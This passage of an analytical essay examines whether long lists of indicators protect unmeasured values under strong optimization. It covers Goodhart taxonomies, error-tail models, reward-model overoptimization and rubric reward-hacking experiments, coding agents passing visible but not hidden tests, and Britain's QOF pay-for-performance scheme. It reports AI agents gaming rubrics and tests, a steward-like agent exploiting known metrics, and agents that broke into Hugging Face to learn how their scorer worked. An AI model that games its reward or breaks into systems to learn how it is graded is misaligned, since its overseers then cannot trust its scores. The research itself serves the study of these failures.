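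A geometric mean helps keep measured attributes from being sacrificed for one another, but it does nothing for an unmeasured one. In the example with 100 attributes, if the floor is 0, a steward that maximizes the geometric mean of the 99 measured ones sets each of them to 1.007 and cuts the hundredth to 0, as it did when it maximized their sum. A geometric mean can also make a dashboard look more careful than it is, because people may mistake balance among the measured things for balance among everything they value.

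Minimum levels work in a similar way. Suppose the steward has a complete list and gives one attribute 101 times its proper weight, but must keep each of the others at 0.5 or higher. True value then ends at 55.4 instead of 6.7, and with a minimum of 0.9 it ends at 93.0. To set these minimums, people don't need to know the right weights, only the levels they refuse to go below. Minimums are therefore a good defence against serious mistakes about weights, though they too apply only to things people measure.

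Minimums could also protect an unmeasured value if the steward gained nothing by exceeding them. If people ask for a level of 1 in each of the 99 measured attributes, the steward needs 198 of the 200 units of budget, which leaves enough to keep the hundredth attribute at 1. But this works only if people set the targets accurately. If they set each target at 1.007 instead, the targets use 199 units, and the hundredth attribute has to fall to 0.

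## Whether measured and unmeasured values stay linked under pressure

In most of the examples so far, the things people value compete for one budget. In reality, many of them rise and fall together. Countries where people live long also tend to have high incomes, clean water and fairly honest courts, though only two of these four are among the steward's indicators. Short dashboards work today partly because someone who knows only a country's life expectancy can guess a good deal about the rest. But people observed these links in countries where nobody was searching for whatever would raise four particular scores as far as possible, as a steward might.

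Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Their models have a single metric, and they add in a footnote that several metrics follow "similar dynamics", though this is truer of some kinds of failure than of others.

### Choosing the plan that looks best

The regressional kind comes from noise. Suppose the steward draws up 1,000 plans for the next decade, and people score each one with a single indicator. The plans' true values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Each score is the plan's true value plus an error, which is also normal with variance 1. The plan with the highest score is probably good, but its error probably also raised its score, and on average it is worth half its score. The winner scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3.

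Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric, but it does little harm. The top-scoring plan is still the best choice people can make from the scores, and searching harder still helps, since the best-looking of a million plans has a true value of about 3.4. Reviewers who know how noisy the indicator is can correct for the effect by halving every score. For that reason, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) think in *Embedded Agency* that this kind seems the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!"). In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critic of the taxonomy doubts that the original law was about this effect. The central banks of the 1970s saw a relationship break down, whereas here a point of score is worth half a point of true value however high the score.

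Averaging more indicators helps a lot against noise. If *v* is the variance of the average's error, each point of average score is worth 1/(1 + *v*) points of true value. When the errors of *k* indicators are independent, *v* is 1/*k*, so with nine indicators each point is worth 0.9 points of true value.

### Shared blind spots

Real indicators are unlikely to have independent errors. An indicator's error is its reading minus the true value, so when something that no indicator responds to gets worse, every reading is too high by the same amount. For example, if a plan closes the schools that teach small languages, the health, income and crime figures don't reflect the loss. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, *v* becomes (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, which never falls below *r*. The table shows what a point of average score is then worth.

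| Indicators averaged | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.2 | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 31 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

In the last column, half of each indicator's error is independent of the others and averages out, while the other half comes from a blind spot they all share. However many such indicators people collect, they learn no more than they would from two independent ones. Adding a tenth indicator with the same blind spot raises the worth of a point by about 0.002, whereas adding one without it raises the worth from 0.64 to 0.74, if people give it about a third of the total weight.

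A shared blind spot also makes a dashboard look better than it is, because it makes the indicators agree more. In this example, two indicators correlate at 0.5 if their errors are independent, and at 0.75 if their errors correlate at 0.5. Someone who saw only the nine scores and took agreement for accuracy would calculate that each point was worth 0.96, when it is worth 0.64. To find the mistake, they would have to compare some of the scores with a separate judgment of how good the plans turned out to be.

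Even so, a higher score means a better plan on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a formula for the normal case that also allows the error to depend on true value. If true value has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and the covariance between them is *c*, then at very high scores each additional point raises expected true value by (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). The numerator is the covariance between score and true value, so if the two start out positively correlated and everything is normal, searching harder never makes the expected result worse.

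Raising the score can reduce true value only if the two were already negatively correlated. If true value has variance *a* = 1, the error has variance *b* = 4, and their covariance is *c* = −1.5, true value falls by a quarter of a point on average for each extra point of score. This could happen if the indicators improved mainly at the expense of things they leave out. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that true value varies more than the error does.

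### Errors that are occasionally enormous

Normally distributed errors are almost never huge. Only about one plan in 30,000 has an error more than four standard deviations too high. Some quantities, such as financial returns, have heavy-tailed distributions, in which the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

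El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed how much the link between measured and true value depends on the distribution of errors. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers, in the style of their models. Plans have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people accept only those above a certain score. The table compares two kinds of error, both averaging 0.15 and independent of true value. One follows an exponential distribution, and the other follows a power law in which the chance of an error larger than *x* is (0.1/*x*)³.

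| Lowest score accepted | Average true value, exponential errors | Average true value, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

With exponential errors, raising the bar above 1 brings no further gain or loss, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a weak Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, results improve as the bar rises until about one plan in ten passes, and then they get worse. Only one plan in 850,000 scores above 10, and it does so because of a rare, large error. A bad plan is nearly as likely to have such an error as a good one, so the result is almost the same as picking a plan at random.

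In the second case, score and true value also become negatively correlated among the plans that pass, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a strong Goodhart's law. A bad plan needs a larger error than a good one to pass, and when errors follow a power law, the larger the error a plan needs, the more its actual error tends to exceed that amount.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective people can safely be. Nine averaged indicators with independent errors correlate with true value at about 0.95. If the errors are normal, their rule suggests that the score stays informative until people are choosing from roughly the top 1% of plans. If the errors follow a power law, people should already be wary of choosing from less than the top third. The second rule seems cautious, because score and true value correlate at 0.96 in the table, and people kept gaining as they narrowed their choice to the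 top tenth.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version. If errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail, then as the selection threshold rises, expected true value returns to its level without selection. If the errors are independent but their tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, expected true value rises without limit, provided true value has no upper limit.

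In RLHF, developers use a penalty to keep a model close to its original behavior, measuring the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose each of the original model's answers scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*³. The trained model could behave the same way, except that it gives an answer scoring above 1,000 once in every thousand answers instead of once in a billion. Its average score would rise by more than 1, while the KL divergence would be only about 0.013. If it instead gave an answer scoring above a million once in every million answers, the average would rise by about the same amount and the divergence would be only about 0.00003. Nearly all its answers would be unchanged, so people may be no better off.

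Laidlaw and colleagues' other penalty, based on χ², would be hard to escape in this way. The first of these models has a χ² of about 1,000, and the second has one of about a million.

Kwa and colleagues checked whether reward models have heavy-tailed errors. They had two open reward models score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that one of the models overrated. The highest-scoring text they found got 2.24, against 0.33 for an ordinary answer, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore seem to have light tails, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible texts, and other measures may behave differently.

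An indicator with a ceiling, such as literacy, can still have an enormous error, because the error is the score minus the true value, and the true value can be terribly low even when the score is 100%. Kwa and colleagues do say, however, that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect, though they call the idea speculative, that the danger may depend less on the measure than on whether extremely bad outcomes are more common than extremely good ones. Putting a ceiling on an indicator can also cause problems. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose profits and losses are capped, which leaves it no incentive to avoid ruin.

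Averaging makes extreme errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them. With nine indicators whose errors are independent and follow the power law above, an extreme error is 81 times rarer in the average than in a single indicator, so a steward that searched 81 times as many plans would find one just as often. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point to robust statistics, which combines measurements in ways that limit the effect of any one extreme value, such as taking the median. If one of 31 indicators is wrong by 1,000, the average moves by about 32 and the median hardly moves. But if that indicator were right because something people love had collapsed, the median would hide the collapse just as well. The median therefore works much better when the indicators all measure the same thing.

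### When errors depend on true value

The encouraging results about light tails depend on errors being independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example where they are not. True value is normal with variance 1. Middling plans, those with a true value between −1 and 1, have errors that are normal with variance 4, and all other plans have no error. The indicator is right on average at every level of true value. Yet only about one plan in a billion has a true value of 6 or more, while about one middling plan in 700 has an error that large. Almost every plan with a very high score is therefore middling, and the expected true value of the top plans goes to 0 as the score needed to be among them rises. The proxies in the last section that were wrong in only a few states caused trouble for a similar reason.

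El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that a much worse outcome is possible, in which expected true value falls without limit as people require higher scores on the indicator. In their worst case, the indicator's errors average 0 and have the same variance at every level of true value, but their tail is heavier where true value is lower. Someone who tested the indicator by measuring the average and spread of its errors would find nothing wrong.

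Lighter error tails are safer when errors are independent of true value, but they can make things worse when errors depend on it. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied a case where true value averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and worse plans get larger errors. Choosing plans that score above 100 lowers expected true value to about 0.0001 with one error tail, and to about 0.000001 with a lighter one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender system that shows a user content and asks whether they want more or less of it. Each user has a fixed underlying taste, but what they ask for drifts towards what they have already seen. The measure used to choose the system underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measure, 61,099, had a goal value of only 986, while the highest goal value of any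 version was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider this compelling evidence about real systems. They worry more broadly that a system that changes the world it acts on can create feedback loops, which can produce heavy-tailed errors.

In these models, optimization stays harmless if large errors become rare quickly enough and don't depend on true value. Many of a steward's indicators might meet the first condition. The second is much less plausible, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models break it. When a steward moves teachers of a small language to clinics, it raises the score and may also lower true value, in which case the loss itself adds to the error.

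### Beyond the range people have seen

In the extremal kind, the proxy reaches values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. People may have learned too simple a relationship, or the world may work differently beyond a certain point. For example, wind speed changes with height in one way near the ground and another way above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule worked out near the ground fails higher up.

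Suppose people have lived with between 0 and 5 units of police surveillance. Each unit adds 1 to the safety score, but the true value of *s* units is *s* − *s*²/100, where the subtracted term is the loss of privacy. At 5 units the score is 5 and the true value is 4.75, so the score seems to measure true value well. True value peaks at 25 when surveillance reaches 50 units, then falls to 0 at 100 units and −200 at 200 units, where the score is 200.

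Eight more safety indicators tested only on the same quiet streets wouldn't help, because they would all leave out the same squared term. An indicator of how closely watched people feel would help, and so would visiting a city that already has 50 units. On most matters, though, no city has gone as far as a steward could, and extra indicators can't replace that missing experience.

*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats both regressional and extremal Goodhart as mistakes of over-optimization that people should be able to avoid. Demski and Garrabrant sound less confident about the extremal kind, since the link between measured and unmeasured values can change sharply and the change is harder to anticipate. They note that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart. That favours limits such as Taylor's quantilizer, which mostly keeps to plans that people might have made anyway.

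### Producing the symptoms without the cause

A link between measured and unmeasured values can hold when an optimizer chooses among existing towns but fail when it changes one. Suppose trust among neighbours lowers crime and fills council meetings. Someone who moves to the town with the least crime will probably find full council meetings too. But a steward that puts a guard on every corner can lower crime without building trust, and the meetings stay empty. This is the causal kind of failure, in which the optimizer's own action breaks the link.

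Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose pupils take two tests. If the teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on both tests go up, and each test becomes a worse guide to the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example for language models. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. If it does, selecting answers by its score produces longer answers that are no better.

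More indicators can help here if they are different symptoms of the same cause. Suppose the steward needs 1 unit of its budget to produce any one symptom of trust directly, and 4 units to build the trust that produces all of them. With three indicators, it will produce the symptoms directly, for 3 units. With five or more, building trust takes less of the budget. People could then get trust without being able to measure it, but only if each symptom takes separate effort to produce. That wasn't so in the example of the two tests, where one course in exam technique raised both scores.

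### An agent that knows the list

In the adversarial kind, someone with different goals exploits the way people use the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of Campbell's law shows that this doesn't require false figures. In the model, people's metric is what they care about plus some irrelevant feature *X*, and an agent that knows this gives high ratings to plans that serve its own goal and also have a high *X*. For example, if a steward's plans score better when they begin in a year with a good harvest, the steward could put its pet projects only into the plans for good years. The projects would be unrelated to the score across all possible plans but common among the plans people approve, even though no reviewer favoured them.

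Incentives can worsen the problem they are meant to solve. In a well-known story about colonial India, possibly untrue, officials paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a steward rewarded for every family it lifts out of poverty could let families become poor first. Counting the poor would expose this trick, and extra indicators often help in this way once people know what to look for. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent acts after seeing the metric, so it can look for a trick that the new indicator misses.

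*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also calls this category too broad to be very useful. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the agent can use any of the other kinds, by exaggerating noise, pushing into unfamiliar territory or breaking a causal link. Extra indicators then help about as much as they would against that mechanism alone, but the agent will tend to choose the mechanism they help with least. If Wang and Huang's conjecture is right, a capable enough agent would also degrade the indicators faster than people could add them.

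Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned in 2022 that their measurements of overoptimization might not hold for systems able to manipulate a proxy on purpose, which the models they studied were too weak to do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer in their test worked. A steward that learned how people computed its scores might find out what none of its indicators measure long before its reviewers did.

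## Experiments that train AI systems on many signals

Developers of language models can test how much a longer list of indicators helps under strong optimization. They train a model on one set of scores, then grade its answers with a measure not used in training. This measure stands in for a value that the indicators leave out.

### One reward model, then several

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human graders, who are expensive. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the true value of an answer. They used it to label 90,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model's answers against one proxy, either through reinforcement learning or through best-of-*n* sampling, which means generating *n* answers and keeping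 the one with the highest proxy score.

With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-*n* sampling, the results fitted the formula

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, whose average score is set at 0, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2 and returns to 0 when *d* is 4. Whatever the values of α and β, the gain disappears at twice the distance that gave the best result. The researchers chose the formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

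Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. If the proxies had differed from the gold model only by normally distributed noise, the gold score would never have fallen, so the proxies must have had some other kind of error. Each proxy was trained to predict one overall verdict, so these curves show what errors in a broad score can do, not what happens when a value is left out.

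Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with several reward models and scored each answer cautiously, for example by the lowest score any of them gave it. With best-of-*n* sampling, this practically eliminated overoptimization and improved results by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, it reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles helped, especially when their members came from separate pretraining runs, but the language model still exploited mistakes that all the members shared.

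This is the shared blind spot that the theory of correlated errors describes. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns of the same problem in panels of AI judges, which may all give higher scores to long answers or familiar phrases. Ensembles also measure one thing several times, whereas a dashboard is supposed to measure many things.

### Training on written criteria

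Rubrics are closer to a dashboard because each one lists written criteria, such as "mentions when to see a doctor", for judging answers to one question. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the share met, weighted by importance. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommended that rubrics cover accuracy, logic, completeness, style and safety, and include criteria for common mistakes.

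In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions. The rubrics they analysed had about 26 criteria per question, close to the number of indicators in the UN's proposed dashboard. They wanted to distinguish a judge's errors in applying the rubric from omissions in the rubric itself.

As a check on the judge, a panel of three leading AI models reviewed the criteria that the trained model had newly earned credit for. With a weak judge on medical questions, the share of these credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving credit when only half of a two-part criterion was met, as if an indicator for staffed clinics counted every open clinic, even those without staff.

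A strong judge didn't solve the second problem. The panel preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8% of medical questions when it marked answers against the rubric, but preferred the original model's for 78.4% when it compared them without the rubric. It also rated several qualities on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
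| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this pattern arose because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing specified content, while under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Listing facts that an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria on errors and unwanted content that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A steward's dashboard would have the same bias if most of its indicators counted things delivered, such as clinics opened, and few recorded what people had lost.

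This evidence is only correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't rebalance the rubric to see whether quality recovered. They also trained only one model for each setting.

### How the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) kept the criteria fixed and changed how they were combined. It trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The physicians' criteria were not used in training.

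Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, the model replied to "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

The paper attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a missed decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. To check this, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming another relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as merely rewording an answer changed it.

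| What the model trained on | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, credited only if all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria, and the model learns to meet one of them every time instead of half the time. Under a weighted sum, its expected reward rises by 0.125 regardless of how it does on the other three. If it is rewarded only for meeting all four, the gain is 0.06 when it meets each of the others half the time, but 0.36 when it meets each of them nine times in ten. So the grouped reward gives the model little for improving on one easy criterion while it often fails the others, and much more for completing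 the whole group, much like the product of values discussed earlier.

Grouping recovered about a third of the loss. Having a judge give one score for the whole list worked about as well as the rewritten groups. In both cases appropriateness stayed well below the original model's, though the original earned its score partly by giving cautious answers that failed most of the detailed criteria. Because points from different groups still add up, padding continued to raise the score.

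The results also varied by subject. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The gain in writing is unexplained, but it is evidence against the claim that optimizing an incomplete list must damage whatever the list omits.

### Varying how many criteria count

A direct test of whether more criteria protect unmeasured qualities would train the same model on 5, 10 and 20 criteria and measure a quality that none of the lists include. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) varied the number of criteria, but only for predicting which of two outputs people would prefer. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points from one criterion to five, by another 1.9 from five to ten, and by another 2.3 from ten to twenty. This supports using many criteria to evaluate outputs when nobody is optimizing against them.

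In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closer to the direct test. They trained models on rubrics but ignored a random part of each rubric at every step. A weaker AI judge supplied the reward, and a stronger one graded answers to a separate set of questions. Without dropout, the weaker judge's score on the medical questions rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for their largest model, where "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

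| Criteria ignored at each step | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly softened the decline and barely changed the peak. In medicine, ignoring 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than ignoring none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough. These results don't favour short lists, because every criterion still counted some of the time during training.

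Ignoring criteria at random resembles the earlier lottery over a steward's indicators, which gives a risk-neutral optimizer the same incentives as scoring all of them. Training is different because it proceeds by small, noisy steps. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads them by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both answers have an expected lead of 2 points, but the lead typically varies by 2 points for the first answer and by only 1 for the second. Training may therefore reinforce broad improvement more steadily than a trick that raises the score on one criterion, though Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition and haven't established it as the cause.

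Dropout works less well when some criteria are near-copies of each other. If three criteria express the same requirement, a 50% dropout removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which gave better results at every model size. Putting more weight on the criteria that best separated good answers from bad did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with a late medical score of 27.0.

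Another approach keeps several rewards separate instead of merging them into one rubric score. Yang and colleagues note that GDPO, a training method that rescales each reward separately, is meant to give a clearer signal, not to address reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training, on the grounds that other remedies leave the faults in place.

### Tests that coding agents can't see

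Programs give a cleaner check, since a test either passes or fails. Zhao and colleagues had AI agents write 30 programs, with an average of 59 visible tests and 93 hidden tests per program. The longest programs had about nine times as much code as the shortest but roughly as many visible tests, so the number of visible tests per thousand lines fell from about ten to about one. The largest gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests was 21 percentage points for the shortest programs and 100 for the longest.

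Agents rarely cheated deliberately. More often, they built features that worked alone but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped records couldn't read columns produced by the code that joined tables. Similarly, a steward could improve every indicator for hospitals and bus services without providing a bus stop at any hospital.

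Adding combination tests to the visible set still gave mixed results even when those tests were about as hard as the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that extra tests help an agent that has the skill but lacks the incentive, and can backfire when the combination is hard to get right. Letting agents search for longer didn't reliably close the gap either.

Programs that cheat usually fail hidden tests. *X-Coder* (2026), a study of models trained on synthetic programming problems, checked 700 attempted solutions by hand and found hacking in 60, mostly memorized sample answers. Of those 60, 59 failed every hidden test. But failing a hidden test doesn't by itself show that a program cheated, because an honest program can fail too, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that an AI judge detected clear cases of hacking well and that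 adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. This favours having inspectors look at how a steward achieved a result, as well as checking the result against figures the steward hasn't seen.

### One faulty score, several ways to optimize it

The damage also depends on where a score's errors lie and how the optimizer searches. Wahi compares training a language model's weights, selecting among its answers, and rewriting its standing instructions as ways to improve its score. Wahi calculated an example with five possible answers but ran no new experiments on language models.

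| Answer | Chance the original model gives it | True quality | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A is too high for two rare answers. Score B is slightly too low for the best answer and far too high for a worthless one that the model already gives half the time, but it is accurate for the rest.

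The next table shows the average true quality each method reaches. "Flexible training" can make any answer more or less likely, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. "Limited prompting" can shift the answers only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. The figures for both use the strongest settings Wahi considered.

| Method | Optimizing score A | Optimizing score B |
|---|---|---|
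| Original model | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Best of 8 answers | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Best of 4,096 answers | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Flexible training | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Limited prompting | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With score A, a little selection helps a lot, but too much does harm. Limited prompting does well because it can't concentrate on the rarest answer. With score B, limited prompting does slightly worse than flexible training because the bad answer was easy to reach. Methods that keep an optimizer near its ordinary behavior therefore give little protection when that behavior already includes what the score overrates.

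A second indicator can help a lot here. If people averaged scores A and B, answer c would score highest, at 0.825, and someone who sampled 4,096 answers and picked the one with the top average would almost always get it. Its true quality is 0.9, the highest possible. Averaging works here because the two scores make their large mistakes on different answers.

Wahi also reports that in a working system, a change to the instructions raised an AI judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new explanations copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of reported defects that were real didn't change, which showed that the improvement was only apparent, as repeat sales did in Manheim's example.

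### From these models to a steward

The researchers could measure every quality they held out in these experiments, and developers could have added the physicians' criteria or the hidden tests to the training reward. The experiments therefore cover only measurable values that people left out, but Neth's objection is about values that people can't measure at all. If rubric training had also damaged values like these, the researchers could not have detected it.

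The held-out measures are also uncertain, because most of the judges were AI models. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, the panel's members agreed fairly well with human experts. But when two judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared science answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model's answers about 1% of the time and the other about 90%.

The models trained on rubrics were also small, with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and evidence about scale is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in more capable coding agents. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one but overoptimized about as much. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models of three sizes against the same weak judge, and the share of undeserved credit rose by about 25 percentage points for each. The models in each of these comparisons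 differed far less than a chatbot differs from a steward. The rubric-trained models also had no influence over which criteria people wrote down, while a steward that advised the statistics office would.

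## Public programmes scored on many indicators

Governments have also tried to steer people with long lists of indicators. In two cases, researchers studied what happened to things the lists left out.

### Paying family doctors on 146 indicators

In April 2004, Britain's National Health Service began paying family doctors partly by results under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. As much as 25% of their income depended on 76 clinical indicators and 70 others covering practice organization and patient experience. A practice earned points according to the share of its patients for whom it met each target. For most indicators, it earned nothing until that share passed 40%, and nothing more once it passed an upper threshold. In 2007, the maximum of 1,000 points was worth about £31,000 per doctor.

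The designers made the list long partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too narrow a range of activities. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, tested whether doctors neglected activities that were not on the list. From 428 indicators of good care, they kept 42 that they could follow reliably in electronic records. The scheme paid for 23 of these activities but not the other 19. For example, it paid doctors to record the cholesterol of patients with coronary heart disease, but not of patients with narrowed arteries in their limbs.

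The sample covered 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. For each activity, the researchers projected the trend from the three years to March 2003 and compared it with what doctors did in the first and third years of the scheme. The table gives the average difference from the trend in percentage points.

| Kind of care | Paid, year 1 | Paid, year 3 | Unpaid, year 1 | Unpaid, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
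| Measuring, such as recording blood pressure | +14.5 | +3.9 | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Prescribing, including flu vaccination | +4.3 | +2.9 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Most of the care that the scheme didn't pay for kept improving, but more slowly than before. For instance, the share of osteoporosis patients who received the recommended drugs rose from 45% in the year before doctors learned of the targets to 59% in the scheme's third year, but it would have reached 73% if the earlier trend had continued. One unpaid activity, recording the weight of patients with osteoarthritis, ended about 12 percentage points above its earlier trend.

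The harm also took time to appear. Someone reviewing the scheme after one year would have found large gains in paid care and no significant change in unpaid care, and might have concluded that the long list of indicators had protected unpaid care. By the third year, 11 of the 19 unpaid activities were significantly below trend.

The upper thresholds should have limited this harm, just as a steward that gains nothing by exceeding its targets could leave resources for everything else. Most practices passed the upper thresholds for most paid activities in the first year, and paid care then levelled off. But unpaid care slipped in those same years. Perhaps keeping paid care at its new level took continuing effort. Doran and colleagues also suggest that on-screen prompts about paid activities during consultations may have made the neglect worse.

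### Whether the payments caused the neglect

The scheme began everywhere at once, so there were no practices outside it to compare with, and the result depends on assuming that earlier trends would have continued. Six of the 23 paid activities were also significantly below trend by the third year, which suggests that some of the trends were too steep to last.

Doran and colleagues had allowed for part of this problem by using a model in which improvement slows as it approaches 100%. They also used the first two years of data to predict the third, which was still before the scheme began, and the predictions were close. Doran and five co-authors added, in a reply to critics on the journal's website, that laboratory results mostly enter the records automatically, so changes in how carefully doctors kept notes would not affect them. Guidelines recommended all 42 activities, paid or unpaid. If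 doctors had come to think the unpaid ones mattered less, it would be an "extraordinary coincidence" that they did so just when the payments started.

It is less clear how much the long list of indicators helped. Doran and colleagues mention it as one feature that may have limited the neglect, along with the lack of financial penalties and other efforts to improve care at the time. Nobody ran the programme with ten indicators and the same money, so the small losses could have had little to do with the number of indicators.

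As in the AI experiments, the researchers could study neglect only of things that somebody had recorded. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme, and its evidence on care the scheme did not pay for comes from the same 19 activities. It also reports some findings on aspects of care that are harder to record. In surveys, patients rated the continuity of their care slightly worse after the scheme began, and many practice staff told interviewers that they gave less attention to patients' own concerns.

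Other studies in the review found benefits beyond the listed indicators. Doctors whom the scheme paid to record risk factors or give advice on stopping smoking in one group of patients sometimes did more of this for other groups too. Hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent fell faster for conditions the scheme covered than for others, although other policies may have contributed. Deaths from the covered conditions did not fall faster than expected from trends in similar countries.

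### When the payments stopped

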